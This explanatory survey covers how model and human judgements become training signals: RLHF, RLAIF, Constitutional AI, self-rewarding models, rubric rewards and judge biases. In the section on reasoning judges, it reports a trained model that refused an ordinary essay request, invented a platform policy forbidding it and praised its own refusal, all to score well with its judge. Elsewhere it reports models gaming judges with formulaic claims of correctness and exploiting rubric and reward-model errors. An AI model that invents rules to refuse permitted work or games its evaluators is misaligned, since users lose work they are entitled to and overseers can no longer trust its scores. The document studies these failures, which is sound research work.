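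Earlier results also show that narrowing isn't inevitable. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L was better than its base model at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. They restarted from the pretrained model each round and limited the number of solutions per problem, which may have preserved variety. But the base model might have caught up at larger values of k than they tested.

The order of the problems may matter most. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. To see why this could work, suppose a problem takes 40 steps, and the model can already do each one but gets it right only half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a trillion attempts, so reinforcement learning on that problem alone would have almost no correct solutions to learn from. If training on shorter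 problems raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the long one 13% of the time. STaR's arithmetic experiments look like a small case of this. GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers at first, and without hints it learned longer sums only after shorter ones. With hints, it eventually solved many nine- and ten-digit sums after training only on shorter ones.

The finding of Yue and colleagues seems right for short runs on problems that a strong base model can already solve occasionally. It holds less well as a general limit, because making unreliable steps reliable can let a model complete longer solutions. Even where training only makes right answers more frequent, it is very useful in practice, because a user with no answer key can't pick the one right solution out of 256.

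By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open problems in mathematics and computer science, and proof checkers such as Lean had verified some of the proofs. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the systems can't have copied the solutions from human text. But the proofs don't settle the dispute over training, because a system can also find a proof by making a very large number of attempts and checking each one. DeepSeek published the reward, the algorithm and the number of training steps for R1-Zero. The developers behind the recent proofs have released the proofs but not the training data for the models that found them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability came from checked solutions, from problems that models wrote, or from human mathematics.

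## How does a model's judgement become a training signal?

Most requests have no answer key. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a summary leaves out the main point, but people can usually say which of two versions they prefer. Developers first turned people's comparisons into a training signal, then began asking models to make the comparisons instead.

### Learning a score from human comparisons

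Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The process has three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** GPT-3 trains on good answers that the contractors wrote, for about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs for the reward model to learn from.
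3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model supplies the scores.

The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these chances. For each pair, training minimises the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher.

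The labels are noisy, because OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The reward model is also reliable only for answers similar to those it has seen. A model that pursued the score alone could drift towards strange text that scores well by mistake. The final step therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β × log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

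Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, p is the current model's probability of writing that answer, p₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.46 points. The average penalty over the current model's answers is β times that model's KL divergence from the starting model.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

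### One AI comparison from start to finish

AI feedback replaces the contractors in the second step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as using an AI proxy in place of the probability that a human prefers one answer to another. The reward model and the reinforcement learning can stay the same.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a standard method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A says to blot the stain, then dab it with cold water and wool detergent. Answer B says to cover the stain with salt for an hour, then machine-wash the jumper on a normal cycle, which could shrink it.

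1. **A first.** The judge reads its instructions, the question and both answers, with A labelled 1 and B labelled 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". Suppose the judge gives the next token a 0.72 probability of being "1" and 0.18 of being "2". Ignoring all other tokens, A's share is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80.
2. **B first.** The labels are now reversed, and the judge gives 0.36 to "1" and 0.54 to "2". A's share is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60.
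3. **Average.** The final probability that A is better is 0.70.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines position bias as a judge giving an answer a different probability when the order of the answers changes. Here, the judge favours whichever answer comes first. If coming first raises an answer's probability by the same amount in both orders, averaging its probability across the two orders cancels the bias.

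The reward model then trains on the probability q = 0.70 instead of a simple choice. With d = r(A) − r(B), the loss is:

L = −[q log σ(d) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))]

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5. Then d is −0.5 and σ(d) is 0.38, so the reward model gives A only a 38% chance. The loss is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.47, or about 0.82. Training raises A's score relative to B's. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 when A leads by 0.85 points, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. A label of 1, which a single human choice would give, would keep pushing the scores further apart.

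The fact that a normal wash can shrink wool has now influenced the reward model through the judge's preference, although nobody wrote that fact down. Lee and colleagues note that this is a form of distillation. If the judge had treated a normal wash as safe for wool, it might have preferred B, and the reward model would have learned the mistake.

### Constitutional AI

Developers can also give the judge criteria to apply. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and used it in two stages.

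The first stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When the researchers ask the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

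The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without writing one. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

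In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chooses the less harmful one. The judge's prompt includes one of 16 principles for comparing answers, such as choosing the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities become labels for training a reward model, as in the wool example, and reinforcement learning follows.

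When the judge reasoned first, it usually identified the better answer in its reasoning, so the final probability was close to 0 or 1. Training on these probabilities made the model's responses more extreme, so Anthropic limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6 between the two answers, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4.

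Even so, too much training led the model to scold users or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help and required no new human labels.

People still supplied a great deal:

| Human input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revisions and 16 for comparisons |
| Worked examples of critiques, revisions and comparisons | A small set |
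| Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 |
| Comparisons of which answer is more helpful | 135,296 |

A model wrote another 140,335 harmful prompts, and the judge made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The reward model was trained on these and on human comparisons of helpfulness, which made up about 43% of the total. The model at the start of the first stage had also learned helpfulness from human feedback. Constitutional AI therefore removed human labels for harm but still used human feedback for helpfulness.

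The principles contain little information. A judge can apply "wise" or "ethical" to a question about wifi only because it has learned from human writing how people use those words. The principles mainly select which part of that knowledge becomes a training signal.

### Reading a score directly from the judge

Like human ratings, a reward model can become outdated as the model it trains changes. Lee and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the reward model. In their direct method, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities:

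score = Σ i × P(i), summed over i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives one answer probabilities of 0.5 for a rating of 7, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 9, the answer's score is the weighted average, 7.7. If it gives another answer 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 6 and 0.2 for 8, the score is 6.9. The most likely rating is 7 for both answers, but the first has a higher average.

Two summarization models were trained with the same small judge, one on the judge's direct scores and the other through a reward model. People preferred the first model's summaries 60% of the time. In a test on helpful conversation, the judge was identical to the starting model, and people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time. No stronger teacher was involved, so this gain looks like sharpening.

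Rentschler and Roberts used an even simpler question in their 2026 experiment with a self-judging model. The judge reads a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% before it collapsed, though some of the rise may have come from the model learning the required answer format.

The solutions became formulaic as accuracy fell. Some included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four different models' verdicts did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model learned to use phrases that drew favourable verdicts from most of them. The judges apparently shared weaknesses, which may explain why a few true answers helped more than extra judges did.

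### Models that reward themselves

A fixed judge may also fail to keep up with the model it trains. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to improve both together by using one model for both jobs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the explanations and scores in the judging examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then has four steps:

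1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity, and the method averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and the model trains on these pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model.

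The three versions of the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of 805 prompts, as judged by GPT-4. The model also became better at judging. However, it improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. After the initial human examples, no person or stronger model supplied judgements for training.

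*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, that also trains the judge directly. The model writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgements. This last set of judgements provides training pairs for judging, but it comes from the same model and could repeat its errors.

In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on medical and scientific questions with itself as judge. It did only slightly worse than when it trained with larger judges, including one with 30 billion parameters. A small model therefore does not always need a stronger judge, although this result comes from only one small model.

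### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that gives its verdict immediately can do little computation on a difficult comparison. A reasoning judge writes out its analysis first. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a judge that writes its own principles for each question, uses them to criticise the answers, and then gives scores. It can repeat this process and combine the results by voting. Any improvement from repetition comes from the extra computation, since the judge receives no new information.

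In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model provides a better training signal when it reasons. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of correct judgement and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these small judges gave only a score, while others also trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The small judges then supplied rewards for training other models.

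On a fixed set of answers, reasoning and non-reasoning judges showed similar agreement with gpt-oss-120b. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. But the two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

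The high scores were misleading. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters claimed that platform policy forbade it to write text, invented a policy to that effect, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples the researchers read. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test.

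The reasoning judges received more information from gpt-oss-120b than the other judges did, and probably learned its weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the models those judges supervised no longer earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Agreement scores also rose with longer reasoning, from 79.9 for judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens to 86.0 at 200 tokens and 89.3 at 982. The experiment shows that reasoning makes a small judge a closer substitute for a large one, but training quality still depends on whether the large judge can recognise a good answer.

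### Splitting a judgement into criteria

A single score doesn't show what the judge rewarded. A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, each of which the judge can check separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and calculate:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for the wine stain might look like this, using the weights from their experiments:

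| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes loose wine before washing (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids advice that could shrink wool (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends a wool detergent (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains what to do with a dried stain (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.34 |

An answer key is a rubric with one criterion, "the final answer is correct". In another version of the method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. This worked better than adding up fixed weights, but it is harder to see why an answer received its rating. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubrics that give faults negative weights, and treats the total as a proxy for quality that a model may learn to exploit.

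The information in a rubric can come from experts, reference answers or the model that writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues compared these sources by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 medical conversations. They tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
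| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A model-written rubric improved the score by 8.1 points over a plain rating, and basing the rubric on a reference answer added another 3.9. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones based on a reference answer. However, the test also used rubrics, which favours models trained on them, and in the main experiments the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, rubrics had a relative advantage of at most 7% over plain ratings.

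Models can learn to exploit a judge even when it uses rubrics. Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b. Before any fine-tuning, this raised its agreement score from 41.7 to 60.9. But models trained with the rubric-guided judge still learned to exploit it.

The wording of the judge's task also affects training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings gave the better average result in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, even though that judge was less accurate when it gave ratings. One likely reason is that ratings produce fewer groups in which every answer gets the same score, and group relative policy optimisation learns nothing from such groups. Many of the differences were small,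 and the trained models had fewer than 2 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also found that asking for the verdict before the written critique usually worked better than the reverse. This seems to conflict with the results for reasoning judges, but the advantage was largest for a 3-billion-parameter judge, whose critiques may often have been wrong and misled its verdicts. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their small judges to reason. Writing an explanation first probably helps only if the judge can reason well about the task.

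Some criteria don't need a model's opinion because a program can check them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes rubrics with criteria proposed by several frontier models. A program checks facts with known targets, such as the text in an image, and a judge assesses the rest against a reference. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge decides for each criterion whether to run code.

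A fixed rubric may miss faults that appear later in training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) cites DR Tulu, a system that updates its rubrics with newly discovered information as the model trains.

Human experts can also write the criteria, leaving a judge model only to check whether responses meet them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, split between training and validation, with an average of seven expert-approved criteria each. Running the judge for 50 training steps cost about $12. The trained model improved most on style, wording and format. Some factual criteria remained unmet, and the judge can't reward a required fact that the model never produces.

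### What developers report

Anthropic says in an early explainer that Constitutional AI improves on RLHF and partly replaces it. In the original experiment, the replacement was partial because people still judged helpfulness. The explainer describes the research method and is not evidence of how Anthropic trained its 2026 models. Developers can also use a constitution to generate documents that teach a model values, rather than to judge its answers.

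Developers of open models publish more detail about how they use judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among the models trained on preference data judged by a model. Usually, several models answer each prompt, and a judge scores or ranks the answers. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of this kind, takes four answers per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with one of the others.

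Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on preference pairs that require no judge. Each pair contains an answer from a large model and one from a small model of the same family, such as Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and the larger model's answer is labelled as better. The signal comes from the known difference between the models, so it may be unreliable on subjects that neither model learned well.

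Melikidze and colleagues tried to use the judge less. Their system collects answers from 30 open models and estimates each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. It then sends the judge only one pair of answers per prompt, chosen because they probably differ greatly in quality. Models trained on these pairs matched or beat models trained on standard datasets, while using as little as one sixth as much judged data.

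## Is AI feedback as good as human feedback?

The most direct way to compare human and AI feedback is to have people and a model label the same pairs of answers, then train on each set of labels in the same way. Lee and colleagues did this at Google in 2023 with about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless conversation. People had already compared all the pairs, and the researchers had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, compare them again. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

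Human raters assessed the results. The baseline is the small model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns show estimates of what the raters would have chosen if all answers had been the same length.

| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | AI, equal length | Human, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
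| Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose the model trained on AI feedback over the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation, both statistically indistinguishable from an even split. AI feedback was clearly better on harmlessness. Models trained on either kind of feedback wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the baseline's, and the extra length accounted for more than half of their lead over the baseline.

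The judge did not need to be larger than the student. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries, people preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time, close to the 71% with the large judge. This is surprising because the small judge matched human labels on only 62.7% of comparisons, against 78.0% for the large one. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries), yet the final language models were equally good. A judge's agreement with individual human labels is therefore a weak guide to how useful its labels are for training.

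The tasks were easy to judge. The summaries averaged about 160 characters, so a rater could read two in seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. Raters with less time may be swayed by style, as those who rated ChatGPT's imitators seem to have been. Lee's team noticed that the model trained on human feedback sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI feedback wrote less fluently. But a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference. The experiment is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for short texts, but it provides little evidence about long reports, software or specialist advice.

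### Judging answers or writing them

When the judge is stronger than the student, an improvement may come from access to the stronger model and not from feedback as a method. Sharma and colleagues tested this by also having the stronger model write answers for the student to imitate. They used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and compared three ways of training the same base models:

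- **Imitating a weaker model.** The student trains on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- **Adding feedback.** The student trains on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then compares pairs of answers to the other 90%, and the student trains on its choices with direct preference optimisation.
- **Imitating the stronger model.** The student trains on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

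When a student model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, adding feedback from GPT-4 usually raised its win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But simply training the student to imitate GPT-4's answers worked as well or better for every base model. When the student started from GPT-4's answers, feedback from GPT-4 added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. The test should have favoured feedback, because the model that supplied it also judged the final answers.

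The explanation they propose is that feedback, like sharpening, can only choose among answers the student already writes. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model leads to:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a student model writes a mediocre answer (reward 0) 90% of the time and a good one (reward 1) 10% of the time. If β is 0.5, training raises the probability of the good answer to about 45%. If the student never writes an excellent answer with a reward of 2, the probability of that answer stays at zero, but imitation can teach it directly.

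Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The student's answers centred on the 40th percentile and the teacher's on the 80th. After training on 500,000 comparisons of its own answers, the student had improved but was still well below the teacher, while imitating the teacher's answers brought it close. A smaller β would let the student move further, but the student would also exploit errors in the learned reward. If the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher, feedback could make it better than the teacher, which plain imitation would not do.

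Human feedback can add to what a model learns from human demonstrations, because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The answers they write may therefore be worse than the ones they would choose. In Lee's experiment, raters preferred each feedback-trained model's summaries to the original human-written ones about 80% of the time. For a model, though, comparing two answers can take more computation than writing one, because it has to read both first.

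Sharma's result therefore applies mainly to distillation, where a developer can get answers from a stronger model. It doesn't explain why a judge the same size as the student worked almost as well in Lee's experiment. It is also of little use to the developer of the strongest model, who has no better model to imitate.

### What the same money buys

Most comparisons use equal numbers of human and AI labels, although AI labels are much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost about 6 cents in 2023, less than a tenth of the human price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the human and synthetic data that equal budgets could buy. They put a human-labelled pair at $1.30, and a pair written and labelled by models at about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. At those prices, $100 bought 76 human-labelled pairs or about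 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness.

They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. The results depended on the task:

- **Helpfulness.** Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars, then levelled off. The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, needed a budget of $13,000 to overtake it for Llama and Qwen, and still fell short for Olmo.
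- **Summaries.** Human data never caught up. With Llama, it reached a win rate of 59% at $13,000, against 72% for synthetic data at a much lower cost. With Qwen, 230 human examples cut the win rate from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 to get back to where it started.

In some cases, adding more synthetic data eventually made models worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

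It is unclear from this comparison how much human judgement itself matters, because the human and synthetic datasets also contained different answers. The synthetic answers came from a recent model, while the human-labelled summaries came from a dataset published in 2020. The results were also scored by an AI judge, which may favour models trained on AI preferences. When two of the researchers checked 50 summary comparisons, they agreed with each other on 60%, while one agreed with the judge on 78% and the other on 66%. With so few comparisons, these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.

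Human datasets also varied widely. HelpSteer3's annotators compared chatbot answers under written guidelines. Another dataset, SHP, has preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made every model worse. Reddit users may upvote a joke or an early comment as much as a useful answer.

### Combining human and AI labels

Simply pooling the two kinds of label has not helped much. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, not a significant difference. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between the two sources. For helpfulness, synthetic data was so much cheaper that 1% of the budget bought more synthetic pairs than the other 99% bought human ones. The mixtures almost never beat the better source used alone. For Llama on summaries,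 the mixtures scored between 52% and 56%, below either source alone.

A more promising approach is to send each comparison to whichever source suits it. Miranda and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which people labelled selected comparisons and a model labelled the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, built on this by asking which people's preferences a model is likely to get wrong. For each comparison, a small model estimates the probability p that a particular person prefers answer A. Three stronger models make the same estimate, with an average of μ. The expected error of the small model's label is then:

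expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model gives 90% and the stronger models average 20%, the expected error is 0.65. If they all give 90%, it is 0.09, so a human label is more useful in the first case. The method can also prioritize people the labels represent poorly. In one setting, a comparison from someone whose labels scored 0.6 for accuracy counted about four times as much as an equally uncertain one from someone whose labels scored 0.9.

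With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. However, the "people" were simulated characters whose preferences came with the dataset. Real people are less consistent, so the method may save less labeling in practice.

Routing is easier to control when there is a correct answer. *HyPAC* (2026) describes a system that divides labelling among a quick model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. On a set of mathematics problems, the system cost 78.5% less than using experts alone and kept the error rate below 5%.

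Human labels can also guide the AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on tests of choosing the better answer. Adding preference pairs that models had filtered raised the score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. When the AI judges saw similar examples that people had already labelled, their filtering improved the score by another 0.9 points. The final pipeline used this method to select 26 million pairs, and people checked only a small part of the data.

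The human advantage depended heavily on the guidance and tools annotators had. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them model-written criteria for each comparison increased the gain to 1.1 points. With a full checking procedure that included search engines, running code and AI assistants, the gain reached 3.2 points. Much of the benefit came from careful checking, and the experiment doesn't show how well AI judges would do with the same tools.

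### Measured biases of AI judges

Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias trains the student to produce whatever the judge favours. The simplest example is a bias towards answers in a particular position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, PaLM 2 S in 21% and PaLM 2 XS in 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always favoured the first summary, and the smaller ones the second. When a judge's choice depends on the order like this, averaging over both orders tends to give a label near 50%, which gives the reward model little to learn from.

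Style also has a large effect on reward models. The Skywork researchers report results on RM-Bench, which varies features such as length and formatting separately from content. One 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer 92.1% of the time when style favoured it, but only 54.0% when style favoured the worse answer. Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5%, so better training data can reduce this bias considerably.

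Judges also seem to prefer their own answers, but this may be because those answers really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by comparing the judge's scores with independent assessments of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also point out that a judge that answered a question badly may be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them.

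They therefore looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They measured the probability that the judge gave to its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. The difference between the two probabilities is the part that depends on who wrote the answer. These are results for general requests, where a panel of other models decided which answer was better:

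| Judge | Probability given to its own worse answer | Excess over another model's poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Ordinary error explained most, but not all, of the apparent self-preference. Among these Qwen models, the larger ones made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes depended on who wrote the answer. Results vary between judges and tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference across ten judges after accounting for quality. Judges may also favour models that behave like them, according to evidence cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). If so, a panel of related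 models would share the bias.

Some AI judges also make many mistakes on hard questions. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and programming, GPT-4o chose correctly 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reasoning model o3-mini reached 86.2% at its highest setting. Asking the same judge repeatedly does not reliably correct its mistakes. The judge that labelled Banerjee's synthetic data agreed with its own majority verdict in about 90% of votes, but those votes could have been consistently wrong. In Lee's experiment, averaging several sampled explanations made the judge agree with people less often.

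### How optimisation exploits the errors

Training favors answers that score well, whether they are good or the judge overrates them. Suppose a judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, with both following independent bell curves. If a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of its lead over the average score is due to the judge's error.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons after swapping some of the labels. Each model then scored up to 64 answers to a prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels assessed the top-scoring answer. With half of the labels swapped, the training data contained no information about preferences, and the chosen answers were no better than random ones. But the faulty model's scores for its chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers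 increased. Its scores also correlated more strongly with answer length than those of the model trained on the original labels (0.39 against 0.16), so optimising for its scores would favour longer answers.

Smaller faults in the labels are hard to notice. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of the two models Wu tested, swapping about 16% halved the average score gap between better and worse answers. Swapping labels on the closest comparisons did far more damage than swapping the same number of clear ones.

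Wu cites a real case of this, a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

### How reliable are human raters?

Human labels would be a poor reference point if people did not know or remember what they preferred. Wu tested this with 50 people recruited online, who chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 cases.

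One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant defended that answer as "specific and accurate".

The result suggests that many preferences between similar answers are weak, and that a rater's written explanation is poor evidence of why they chose an answer. It does not mean that 91% of human labels are wrong, because the participants had made a real choice before the swap, and a normal labelling system would have recorded it correctly. Some may also have noticed the swap but said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

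Wu similarly tested 15 models by telling each that it had chosen the other answer. Nine almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But some models were relying on the reasoning they had just written. When the conversation included only its choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change its mind, the typical model did so about 91% of the time. A judge in a labelling system usually gives its verdict only once, so such pressure matters more when a judge discusses its verdict with someone.

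Experts may disagree for better reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same guide to score 360 model-written responses to invented mental health messages on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

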